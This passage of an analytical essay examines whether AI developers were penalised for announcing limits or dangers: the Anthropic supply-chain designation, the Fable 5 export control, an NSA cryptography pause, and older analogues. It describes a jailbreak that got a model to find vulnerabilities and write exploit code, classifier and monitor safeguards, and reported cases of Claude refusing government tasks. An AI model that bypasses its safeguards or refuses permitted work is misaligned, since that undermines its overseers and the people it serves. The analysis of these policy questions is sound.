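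OpenAI kept much more technical control than Anthropic had. Anthropic delivers a finished model to the department or its contractor, and after that it can't see the prompts, change the model or shut it down. Claude Gov includes a monitor that scores prompts for risk, but the monitor cannot intervene and Anthropic cannot see the scores. A contract clause was therefore the only way Anthropic could limit these two uses after delivery, which may be why it would not give the clause up. OpenAI can update its classifiers while the department is using the system. It does not say whether they block requests or only flag them, but a classifier that blocked a request during an operation would be closer to a veto than a contract clause Anthropic cannot enforce.

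The companies disagree about which of them was more careful. OpenAI claimed that its agreement had more guardrails than Anthropic's and criticized labs that rely mainly on usage policies. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei called the safety layer in OpenAI's deal "safety theater". If Amodei is right, the department penalized the more careful company, but if OpenAI is right, it penalized the company with firmer wording and weaker protection.

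Timing also complicates the comparison. OpenAI reached its deal after Hegseth had threatened Anthropic. It said one aim was to calm relations between the department and the labs, and it asked the department to offer every lab the same terms. The department may have given OpenAI better terms to show that a leading developer would sign.

### The department's case for operational control

In his memo, Michael argued that by insisting on terms stricter than the law, "Anthropic seeks to grant itself an operational veto". The argument is serious, and it doesn't depend on the insults officials directed at the company.

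The case against a supplier setting its own limits starts with who should decide how the military uses force. The law already limits domestic surveillance, and the department has its own rules on autonomous weapons. Officials answer to Congress, the courts and ultimately voters for how they apply those rules, while a supplier that adds its own limits does not. Amodei accepted part of this argument, writing that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions".

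Someone also has to interpret a written limit, sometimes quickly. Suppose an officer approves in advance an attack on any vehicle that matches a description, and Claude then finds the vehicles. Lawyers could disagree about whether this is lethal autonomous warfare, and a commander might not have time to wait for an answer. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said at a December meeting that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. An Anthropic executive later spoke with a software vendor and questioned Claude's use in a military operation. Military planners would have to prepare for a refusal even if Anthropic would almost always agree.

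Removing the clause might not remove the limit, because Claude's training stays in the model whatever the contract allows. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the majority stressed that Anthropic trains Claude to follow a "constitution", a set of principles that the company believes gives the model values and a personality. The majority added that restrictions inside Claude had more than once stopped it from performing tasks for government users. The department can test a model before using it, but testers can only try the situations they think of.

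The department's contractors build Claude into their own products, so it would also not be enough for the department to stop buying Claude itself. An exclusion under § 4713 can cover subcontractors as well as direct suppliers.

After Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic, Thayer (2026) argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that the judge had given too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vital supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology". Thayer, who works at the America First Policy Institute, also filed the only outside brief supporting the department in the D.C. Circuit.

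These arguments justify choosing another supplier more easily than they justify a designation. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to a different vendor. Before officials acted, he also told them that Anthropic had no objection to the operation its executive had asked about. Judge Lin noted that ordinary purchasing rules already restrict subcontracts with companies the government has excluded, and that nothing in the record explained why those rules were inadequate.

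### Why the two courts disagreed

The courts reviewed different actions. Judge Lin considered the § 3252 designation together with the president's and Hegseth's announcements, which included a ban on all dealings between contractors and Anthropic that the government conceded had no basis in the statute. The D.C. Circuit considered only the narrower exclusion under § 4713.

| | Judge Lin, August 27 | D.C. Circuit majority, September 25 |
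|---|---|---|
| Who can pose a supply-chain risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, add malicious functions or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, add malicious functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Main reason for the government's action | Anthropic's public criticism | Anthropic's refusal of an essential contract term |
| Fair procedure | No notice or hearing beforehand | Prompt notice, then a fair chance to respond |
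| Result | Unlawful | Lawful |

Judge Lin read § 3252 as a law against covert acts such as hacking, and concluded that openly insisting on contract terms has nothing to do with sabotage. She pointed out that many of the department's technology suppliers could hide unwanted functions in an update. In her view, Anthropic stood out only because it had asked questions and explained its refusal in public.

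She also found serious faults in how the department reached its decision. The law requires the secretary to determine that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available and to explain this to Congress, but Hegseth supplied only standard phrases. Department rules assign the risk assessment to the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it while he was still negotiating with Anthropic. The justification changed during the lawsuit. On March 17, Michael told the court that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation. In a second declaration a week later, he dropped that claim and described only the risk from future updates.

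Judge Lin's ruling on fair procedure relied partly on an August D.C. Circuit decision about Hesai, a firm the government had labelled a Chinese military company. That decision required the government to give notice before applying such a label unless there was a real emergency, and Judge Lin found none in Anthropic's case. But the government won one claim, because Anthropic had not shown that the president exceeded his constitutional powers. The government also remained free to end its contracts with Anthropic lawfully.

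The D.C. Circuit majority, Judges Katsas and Rao, found "ample support" for the department's view of the risk. They relied on the restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude, the times these had blocked government users, and the uncertainty that followed the question about the military operation. Judge Lin described some of the same events as minor. The one refusal she discussed involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The judges disagreed less about what had happened than about how much risk it implied and how far to defer to the department.

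The wording of § 4713 also helped the department. A company that trains its model to refuse certain tasks is hardly an "adversary", but one could argue that it "manipulates" how the product works. That argument depends on whether "otherwise manipulate" covers open design choices or only acts resembling the sabotage listed before it. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, even though Congress's statements suggest it had other threats in mind.

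Section 4713 normally requires notice before an exclusion, but an agency can delay that notice when national security is urgently at stake. Anthropic (2026) told the court in its brief that it received the department's March 3 determination on March 19, ten days after it sued. The majority still found the procedure fair because the company could contest the decision afterwards. Anthropic did contest it, and the department reaffirmed the designation in June, according to MLex's *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told*.

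On free speech, the majority held that Anthropic was excluded because it refused the contract term, not because it supported more regulation of AI. That doesn't directly contradict Judge Lin, who had found a somewhat different motive, anger at Anthropic's criticism of the department during the dispute.

Judge Henderson dissented. According to Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, she argued that Anthropic did fall within the statute's definition of a supply-chain risk. This is almost certainly a mistake, perhaps a missing "not", because the majority took that position and it conflicts with her warning about what the ruling could mean for other contractors. At the hearing in May she had said of Anthropic, "I do not see any evidence of maliciousness", as Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reported.

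She disagreed on the merits; the same three judges had refused in April to suspend the designation while the case continued. According to Clearinghouse, they weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against having judges manage how the military obtains AI during an active conflict.

On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The petition was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably agree because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The § 4713 designation still stands, but Judge Lin's ruling blocks the one under § 3252. The government's appeal to the Ninth Circuit against her earlier injunction was on hold until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

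### What was the department reacting to?

Anthropic's restriction probably started the dispute. The company's public criticism and the administration's political hostility probably explain why the response went far beyond ending a contract. There is weaker evidence that officials sincerely feared hidden limits, although the ruling in the department's favour depends heavily on the risk of such limits.

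Hegseth's ultimatum is the best evidence that the restriction mattered. His threat depended on whether Anthropic accepted a contract clause that the department was demanding from every supplier, and Axios reported that other model-makers had agreed to it. Amodei had campaigned for AI safety for years without any such action against Anthropic. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reports that an unsigned D.C. Circuit order in April described Anthropic's refusal as the impetus for the designation.

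The ultimatum also weakens the argument that the timing of the measures points to retaliation. Hegseth had set the February 27 deadline two days before Amodei made his public statement, so anyone who knew of it would have expected action that day. Judge Lin answered that the threat itself came only after the dispute had reached the press, and that no earlier document mentioned a supply-chain risk.

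The restriction can't explain the scale of the response. A housing finance agency or the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has no reason to stop using Claude over a disagreement about military uses. The restriction also doesn't explain why Michael emailed Amodei on March 4, the day after the formal designation, to say "we are very close here" on a contract.

Michael's memo gives some support to both explanations, that the government acted because of Anthropic's restrictions and that it acted because Anthropic publicized them. He wrote that the risk rose when Anthropic insisted on its terms, and rose again when it asked for what he called an approval role in operations. He also complained that the company had used the negotiations for public relations and become "increasingly hostile" in the press. Judge Lin treated the complaints about publicity as the main reason for the government's action.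 The government replied that it would have assessed the same risk if Anthropic had refused privately.

OpenAI publicized its own red lines and said openly that the department should not designate Anthropic, apparently without any penalty, so publicity about caution was not enough to provoke one. But OpenAI had just accepted the clause, whereas Anthropic both refused it and criticized the department in public. OpenAI's experience therefore cannot show whether the refusal or the public criticism led to Anthropic's penalty. That would require a comparable company that refused quietly, and there doesn't seem to be one.

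In the announcements, Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY", and Hegseth attacked its "Silicon Valley ideology". In the leaked memo, Amodei blamed the company's treatment partly on its failure to support Trump and its support for AI regulation. Yet the same administration had awarded Anthropic the $200 million agreement seven months earlier, and by April the White House was discussing collaboration on Mythos, the model behind Project Glasswing. Political hostility seems to have made the dispute worse, but there is little sign that it was the cause.

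The last explanation is that officials took the written limits as a sign of hidden ones. A company willing to lose a large contract over a principle might also build that principle into its model without telling the customer. The government argued in court that Anthropic could "preemptively and surreptitiously alter the behavior of the model in advance". A customer could reasonably consider this risk, and if officials believed it was real, Anthropic's openness about its limits became evidence against the company.

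Officials' conduct suggests that they didn't strongly believe Anthropic might hide limits in Claude. Hegseth offered to drop the threat if Anthropic signed, but signing would not remove a hidden limit, and signing under pressure might give the company more reason to add one. His alternative, the Defense Production Act, would have kept Claude in military systems by force. The department also planned to keep using Claude for up to six months. It tests each new model before deployment, and it reported no evidence of tampering from its own audit.

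The department's argument about opacity applies to every supplier. At the hearing, Judge Katsas worried that Claude was "still unpredictable" and Judge Rao called it a "fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Both descriptions fit OpenAI's models too. OpenAI also keeps full discretion over its safety stack and can change it while the department is using it, so OpenAI has more opportunity to add an undisclosed limit than Anthropic has after delivery.

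The department could reply that OpenAI, unlike Anthropic, has agreed to allow all lawful purposes, so a hidden refusal would breach its contract. That difference is real, but it gives the department a remedy only after it discovers the refusal.

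## Do export controls fall on those who announce a danger?

On June 12, 2026, three months after the Department of War objected to limits Anthropic had placed on a customer, the Commerce Department ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models. Anthropic had itself publicized the danger behind the order, warning for months that such models could find and exploit flaws in critical software. Yann LeCun, Meta's former head of AI research, wrote that "one reaps what one sows" and blamed the order on fear-mongering by Amodei.

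A warning can lead to an export control in two ways. Officials may act because the developer announced the danger, when they would have done nothing had they learned of it from another source. Or the warning may only reveal a danger that officials would have acted on however they learned of it. Even in the second case, the developer loses by speaking if quieter rivals have equally dangerous products that officials never hear about. How soon the control followed the warning, and what happened to others whose work was as dangerous, can help distinguish the two cases.

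### From Project Glasswing to Fable 5

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7 but did not put it on sale. The model had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser (Willison, 2026). Project Glasswing gave selected companies and agencies access so that they could repair their software before such abilities became common. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits to the project (Quartz, 2026). It also published a 244-page model card, which describes the model's abilities and test results. This was the first time it had done so for a model it was not selling, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*.

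This combined every kind of visible restraint, yet officials did not publicly object. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* says the company later extended the project to about 150 more organizations in over fifteen countries. Anthropic engineers reportedly helped the National Security Agency (NSA), the US code-breaking and eavesdropping agency, use Mythos against foreign adversaries, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

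Meanwhile, on June 2, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which invites developers to submit advanced models for up to 30 days of security review before release. Lobbying had reportedly cut the review period from 90 days. The law firm HSF Kramer stresses that the order explicitly does not create mandatory licensing or pre-clearance.

A week later, on June 9, Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few Glasswing partners.

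| Model | Who could use it at launch | Reported official action |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview (April 7) | Glasswing partners | None |
| Fable 5 (June 9) | General public | Ban on foreign access, June 12 to 30 |
| Mythos 5 (June 9) | A few Glasswing partners | Same ban, eased for some US organizations on June 26 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 (late June) | A small group of trusted partners | Request to stagger the release |

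Fable 5's main safeguard is a set of classifiers that block risky requests. Anthropic deliberately set them to refuse many probably harmless requests too, such as some routine debugging. With this "safety margin", a user who slips past the classifiers will often reach only harmless material. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that another model, Opus 4.8, would answer the blocked requests. Anthropic also kept customers' data for 30 days to look for misuse, which some customers disliked.

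Before the launch, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers spent thousands of hours trying to break these defences. None found a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities. But Anthropic told the public that narrower jailbreaks existed for every safeguard in the industry and that someone would probably find a universal one eventually.

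### The order of June 12

The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday, three days after the launch. It covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's employees. According to HSF Kramer, the company had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

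The government has not published the order. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* concludes that its most likely basis is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which gives the Commerce Department its main powers over exports of "dual-use" goods and technology, those with both civilian and military uses. The act lets the department send a company a private notice, known as an "is-informed" letter, that it needs a licence for an activity that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. The letter binds only the company that receives it, takes effect at once and requires no public rule.

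The department had often sent these letters to chip companies about particular customers in China. The restriction on Anthropic covered all foreign nationals worldwide, which Just Security calls unprecedented. It applied even to those inside the United States because American export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreign national as an export to that person's country.

Calling the measure an export control also avoided a conflict with the executive order signed ten days earlier, which had ruled out mandatory licensing for new models. Critics quoted in Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* said the June 12 letter amounted to licensing anyway. Legion, a legal technology company whose Canadian staff lost access, sued the government. Anthropic negotiated instead of suing, and on June 26 the department let it restore Mythos 5 to some American organizations. The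 department withdrew the controls on June 30, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

### Did officials fear a jailbreak, China or Anthropic?

The best-documented reason is a jailbreak. Researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing partner that also offers Claude through its cloud service, found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* cites a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the matter with the White House.

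Anthropic argued that this was no reason to recall a product. According to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the method intruded into the safety margin and unlocked only routine defensive work. Less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which stayed on sale to foreigners throughout. Every model Anthropic tried could reproduce the single exploit, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smallest.

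A government could reasonably treat Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 differently after seeing them produce identical code, even though this looks like unequal treatment. The officials may have been worried about what Fable 5's filter was holding back. Suppose they saw a 1% chance that someone could extend the Amazon technique to the model's full abilities, and thought the resulting attacks would cost $20 billion. The expected loss would be $200 million. The same technique would carry a much smaller risk on GPT-5.5, because that model had less to unlock. The government would still need some evidence for the 1%, and Anthropic said officials had given the company only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass.

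How the dispute ended also suggests that the jailbreak mattered. The controls ended after Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* attributes the decision to lift them to security commitments by the company. Anthropic says researchers at the Commerce Department's own Center for AI Standards and Innovation judged both the old and the new safeguards extremely strong.

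A jailbreak of Fable 5 does not explain why the order also covered Mythos 5, which had few of the safeguards a jailbreak would bypass and whose users were already vetted. The jailbreak also does not explain why the rule was based on nationality, since an American criminal could use the same technique.

Fear of Chinese access would explain both features. Chatham House lists it among the pressures shaping American policy on advanced AI, along with distrust between the government and the companies and uncertainty about what the models can do. But the order also shut out close allies. The European Union had negotiated for weeks to get an offer of access to Mythos, and lost it within days. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the administration, was baffled that officials would do this while loosening controls on advanced chip sales to China. Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model, was also among those that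 found the vulnerabilities in the Amazon report, so the control could not have denied China that ability. The department may have restricted access by nationality mainly because export law gave it power over foreigners but no equivalent power over Americans.

The third explanation is hostility to Anthropic, which the government had designated a supply-chain risk in March. Just Security noted speculation that officials were singling the company out. That suspicion fits the short deadline, the lack of written reasons, and the fact that the government had previewed the model before launch and could have objected then. But a hostile department would have had little reason to give up its advantage after 18 days. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result a "fragile truce".

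OpenAI's experience is also evidence against hostility as the main cause. In late June the administration asked it to limit GPT-5.6 at first to a small group of approved organizations, so officials restricted both companies' strongest new models within two weeks. OpenAI had an easier time because it received a request before release, while Anthropic received an order afterwards. Part of that difference comes from timing, because officials can only recall a model that is already on sale. It may also reflect what officials learned from recalling Fable 5.

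Concern about the model's abilities probably drove the decision, and the Amazon report triggered it. Bad relations between the company and the administration may help explain why officials issued a sudden order instead of telephoning, but there is no direct evidence of this.

### What the warning contributed

The order came 66 days after Anthropic's warning, and in that time the company gave more foreigners access to Mythos Preview. If the warning had caused the control, one would expect the control to have come sooner. The order named only Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic said that its other models were unaffected. On its face, then, the order left out Mythos Preview, the model Anthropic had warned about.

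Two later announcements support the same conclusion, since neither appears to have led to an export-control order. On September 1, OpenAI said its Astra model had reached a "critical" threshold for cybersecurity and that the company would at first reserve the model's strongest abilities for trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). In November, Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 to vetted organizations with similar warnings about misuse.

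Even so, the April warning may have mattered indirectly. Without it, officials might have read the Amazon report as describing an ordinary software bug. They knew what lay behind Fable 5's filter because Anthropic had spent two months explaining it. Amodei had also published an essay on June 10 calling for mandatory outside testing and using Mythos as its main example of a threat to national security. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that generally favours light regulation, said that Anthropic had "relentlessly raised the regulatory temperature in Washington", although he also criticized the order for further politicizing AI.

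The developer's announcement revealed a danger more than it caused a control. A government that learned of the same abilities through its own tests would have had the same reason to worry about someone bypassing the model's filter. Either way, the next developer has a similar incentive to say less about what its model can do, because officials will then find it harder to see why a filter that can be bypassed matters.

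### A safeguard under dispute

Fable 5 does not fit the idea that authorities act against written limits and leave safeguards alone. Its release, like Birch's, was wide and relied on a filter and monitoring. The authority had accepted Anthropic's restriction on Mythos Preview for two months, then acted within three days after the company switched to safeguards.

The filter was open to challenge because an official can understand a single failure as easily as a ban. An official needs many tests to learn how often a filter fails, but only one example to show that it can. Amazon had the expertise to find such an example and supplied it. The earlier worked example assumed that an authority contests safeguards much less often than written limits. That assumption is therefore reasonable only until a capable outsider publishes or reports a bypass. After that, the developer has to prove that the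 failure is minor, which is much harder to explain to a minister than the failure itself.

Officials also had no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak was. After the dispute, Anthropic and several Glasswing partners proposed scoring each one on four criteria:

- **Capability gain:** how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools.
- **Breadth:** how many different offensive tasks it unlocks.
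- **Ease of weaponization:** how little effort it takes to turn the technique into an attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily others can obtain it.

By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on the first criterion because other models could do the same work. It might score higher on ease, because it essentially meant asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. A published scale would have shown the company and the department where they differed, though it would not have settled the disagreement.

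Anthropic settled by agreeing to be more cautious. Its new classifier blocks harmless requests more often, and the company promised the government earlier access to its models and safeguards, dedicated staff and a large amount of computing power for joint research. This resembles the ratchet effect, in which a regulator asks more of a firm that has shown it can deliver. The Commerce Department wanted Anthropic to do more to limit its models, although the Department of War had wanted it to do less. Anthropic responded to the June order by asking for rules that would apply equally to all frontier developers.

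### The bird flu papers

The Dutch government had earlier used export law against an announced danger. In September 2011 Ron Fouchier, a virologist at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, told a conference in Malta that his laboratory had made the H5N1 bird flu virus spread through the air between ferrets. Ferrets catch influenza much as people do, and H5N1 had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections. Fouchier told the journal *Science* that the virus was probably one of the most dangerous anyone could make. A US biosecurity advisory board then recommended that journals omit the details of his experiment and a similar one by Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin.

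Fouchier later gave a more reassuring account, saying that the ferrets infected through the air had not died. The board reversed itself in March 2012 and supported publishing both papers. But the Dutch government told Fouchier that he needed an export licence to send his revised manuscript to *Science*, because a 2009 European regulation controlled technology related to dangerous viruses. He applied under protest, and the government granted the licence within days. The paper appeared that June.

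Erasmus challenged the licence requirement in court. The regulation exempts basic scientific research and information already in the public domain. In September 2013, the District Court of North Holland ruled that neither exemption applied. It held that Fouchier had pursued a practical aim, making the virus transmissible through the air, and that he had produced something new by combining known methods. An appeal court set the judgment aside in 2015 on procedural grounds, without deciding whether he had needed a licence.

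The regulation covered the virus before Fouchier announced his experiment, and it applied regardless of publicity. But he had sent the first version of the manuscript to *Science* in 2011 without a licence, and virologists had long published work on H5N1 without one. By the time of the second version, people around the world were discussing the experiment. The announcement seems to have caused officials to enforce a rule they had been ignoring.

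Kawaoka is a partial comparison. He drew less attention to the danger, and he published in *Nature* in May 2012 without an export licence. However, he worked under American rules, which exempt research meant for publication, and he had put one gene from H5N1 into a milder human flu virus. The American board that reviewed both papers at first recommended the same treatment for each, but later approved Kawaoka's unanimously and Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6. The differences in danger and in law are large enough to explain the different outcomes without any penalty for speaking out.

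The Dutch government also had a respectable case for requiring a licence. Export controls exist to stop the spread of information like a recipe for a pandemic virus, and a government that learns of one from a conference talk can hardly be expected to ignore it. The licence delayed Fouchier only briefly. The effect on other virologists may have been more serious, since the case suggested that export authorities were likely to intervene if researchers described their own results as dangerous.

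### PVH and Xinjiang cotton

China's action against PVH, the American owner of Calvin Klein and Tommy Hilfiger, involved a restriction but no dangerous product. In 2020 PVH announced that it would stop working with factories and mills that used cotton from Xinjiang, where China has detained large numbers of Uyghurs and investigators have reported forced labour. In September 2024 China's Ministry of Commerce opened an investigation with a notice accusing PVH of boycotting Xinjiang cotton "without factual basis" and violating normal market principles.

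The ministry was using its unreliable-entity list, which it created in 2020. The ministry can list a foreign company that endangers China's sovereignty or security, or one that cuts off normal dealings with Chinese firms and seriously damages them. It can then restrict the company's trade with China, its investments there and the entry of its staff. In January 2025 the ministry announced a preliminary finding against PVH, and on February 4 it added the company to the list without saying which sanctions would follow.

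Here the ministry objected to PVH's caution itself. PVH had not revealed a hazard in its own clothes, and the ministry did not want it to take more care, so the case is closer to the Department of War's dispute with Anthropic than to the June order. In the ministry's view, a foreign buyer was excluding an entire region's producers because of allegations that China denies.

PVH's statement alone did not bring this about, since four years passed before the investigation. By then the restriction was no longer purely voluntary. Since 2022 American law has presumed that goods from Xinjiang involve forced labour and has banned their import unless the importer proves otherwise. Every large clothing company selling in the United States therefore had to avoid Xinjiang cotton, but PVH was the only one the ministry listed that February. The company's explicit policy may have made it a convenient choice,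 because the ministry could cite the policy without investigating supply chains.

Trade politics explains the timing better. The investigation began the day after the United States proposed banning Chinese software from connected cars, and the listing came on the day new American tariffs on Chinese goods took effect. The ministry also listed Illumina, an American maker of gene-sequencing machines, at the same time, and Illumina had no comparable stance on cotton. China probably wanted to retaliate against American companies, and PVH's restriction probably helped make it a target. If so, the announcement contributed to the penalty, but if PVH had been quieter, China might just have penalized a competitor instead.

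### The request to pause cryptography research

In December 2026 several news organizations reported that the NSA had asked leading AI developers to pause research into breaking encryption. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the developers had first gone to the government themselves. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on the relevant mathematics. They had not broken the encryption in general use, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. Intelligence officials worried that China might steal the work.

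*NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, a Reuters report carried in The Jerusalem Post, dates Anthropic's pause to October and Google's to November, and says that OpenAI paused too. *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research* (Wheatley, 2026) places the NSA's order in the days just before its public warning of December 2. The earlier dates are more convincing because they come from people familiar with the pauses, and Wheatley's article repeats them.

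Anthropic and OpenAI have not confirmed a pause. In a joint statement on December 5 (Anthropic, 2026), they said their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had promptly reported these to the government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. The weaknesses do not affect the newer American standards designed to resist quantum computers and, according to the companies, pose no immediate threat to the public. The companies had restricted access to the findings, withheld their methods and begun adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. They also endorsed the view that slowing legitimate research would not prevent adversaries from making the same discoveries, which suggests they are not content with a pause.

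Three days later the NSA said that it was "not slowing down advances in technology, contrary to reports", according to The Straits Times' *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms* (2026). The agency described its role as protecting the companies from foreign spies. This does not quite deny that it asked for a pause in one field, since it could have done so and still believed that it was helping technology to advance.

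In this case the disclosure almost certainly led to the request, because the NSA acted on what the companies told it about unreleased models. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) says the NSA cited the companies' private disclosures when it urged everyone to upgrade their encryption sooner. But the danger was real, and the companies' openness does not seem to have offended anyone. The White House publicized their joint statement, and the director of national intelligence praised cooperation between the companies and the government. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the government was right to make the decisions about such research.

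Public announcements about cryptography seem to have caused less trouble than the private report. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and another on a deliberately weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither attack affected a system in use. On November 30, when its pause had reportedly lasted more than a month, the company announced a theoretical attack on encryption standards designed to resist quantum computers, which independent cryptographers judged impractical. The NSA therefore seems to have cared more about a finding's practical importance than about how publicly a company announced it. The July paper may still have drawn the agency's attention, since it came out during the private conversations.

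All three companies that approached the government reportedly stopped work, so the pause did not penalize one relative to another. But a laboratory that had found the same weaknesses and told nobody could have carried on. One of Reuters' sources said that Anthropic's researchers were extremely frustrated, according to Wheatley, and some experts put the best Chinese models only about 90 days behind. The cryptography case suggests that a confidential channel like the one in Ding's model can also set back the developers who use it, if the official who receives the report may stop the research.

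The public record may also omit some controls on quiet developers. VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than people realize, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them without explaining why. Such hidden controls would make announcing a danger look riskier, compared with staying quiet, than it is.

The NSA is also considering formal rules. Reuters' sources said these could require security clearances for sensitive cryptography work in the AI industry, limit customers' ability to use commercial models to find weaknesses, and give the agency the first look at any significant result. Critics told Reuters that a clearance requirement could stop foreign researchers from continuing work they had begun, much as the June order cut off Anthropic's foreign staff from Fable 5. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, said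 there was "no way to maintain a monopoly over math". The first-look rule would, however, improve on the present arrangement by obliging every American laboratory to report its findings, so the NSA could no longer ask only those that volunteered them to stop.

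## Were technology firms punished for moderating content or limiting tracking?

The effects of the 2026 disputes on AI developers are still unclear, but several older technology cases have concluded. In the clearest case, a New York court in 1995 exposed an online service to greater liability because it moderated users' posts. Competition authorities have since objected to firms' privacy rules and emissions limits. Those cases are harder to judge because the firms' restraint could also weaken competition.

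### Prodigy and CompuServe

Under traditional American libel law, a publisher such as a newspaper is liable for the libels it prints, while a distributor such as a bookshop is liable only if it knew, or had reason to know, that it was selling something defamatory. In the 1990s, courts had to decide whether an online service was more like a publisher or a distributor.

In *Cubby v. CompuServe* (1991), a federal court ruled for CompuServe without a trial, deciding that it was a distributor. The disputed statements appeared in a newsletter, part of a large electronic library that CompuServe offered its subscribers. An outside contractor managed that part of the library, and CompuServe had no opportunity to review the newsletter before it went online. The court reasoned that a company with so little editorial control was like a library, so it could be liable only for what it knew or should have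 known.

Prodigy, a competitor with at least two million subscribers, presented itself as a family-oriented service. In October 1994 an unknown user of its "Money Talk" bulletin board accused Stratton Oakmont, a brokerage firm, of criminal fraud, and the firm sued Prodigy. In the New York Supreme Court's *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995), Judge Stuart Ain of that court, which is a trial court despite its name, ruled that Prodigy was a publisher. The ruling relied on four things:

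- **Public statements.** A Prodigy executive had written newspaper articles that claimed editorial control and likened the service to a newspaper.
- **Guidelines.** Prodigy published rules on what users could post.
- **Software.** A program screened every post for offensive language.
- **Staff.** "Board leaders" enforced the guidelines and could delete posts.

Prodigy replied that nobody could review 60,000 messages a day by hand, and that it had stopped trying long before the posts about Stratton appeared. Judge Ain noted that Prodigy had produced no documents to show this, and held that it still exercised editorial control, even if that control was incomplete. The judge agreed with *Cubby* that bulletin boards should generally count as distributors, but found that Prodigy had made a "conscious choice, to gain the benefits of editorial control" and had to accept the resulting liability.

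If one message in 10,000 was defamatory, or six a day, and Prodigy's moderators caught five of them, Prodigy would be liable as a publisher for the sixth. A service that removed nothing would be liable for none of the six until it had reason to know about them. Judge Ain answered the objection that this would drive services to give up moderation by saying that customers would pay for a moderated service. But they would have to pay enough to cover the service's liability for every libel its moderators missed.

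The two cases were not perfectly comparable, since CompuServe's involved an outsider's newsletter and Prodigy's involved a board it ran itself. But the judge expressly attributed the different result to Prodigy's moderation, which makes this unusually direct evidence for the treatment claim. Reason, a libertarian magazine, called the judge's reasoning puzzling. Newsstands also choose what to sell, and nobody treats them as publishers.

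Prodigy fared worse than CompuServe because it enforced its rules itself, with software and staff, and advertised that it did. CompuServe also had standards, which its contractor had agreed to apply, so written rules alone did not decide the outcome. Prodigy's own policing counted against it, as a firm's policing can in Arlen's model of corporate crime.

Prodigy moderated partly to attract families, but its moderation did nothing to stop rivals from competing. The ruling's direct cost was also limited. Judge Ain had decided that Prodigy was a publisher and the board leader was its agent, but had not awarded damages. According to the Digital Media Law Project's *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (2007), the parties settled that October, apparently before the judge ruled on Prodigy's request to reconsider.

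### How Section 230 removed the penalty

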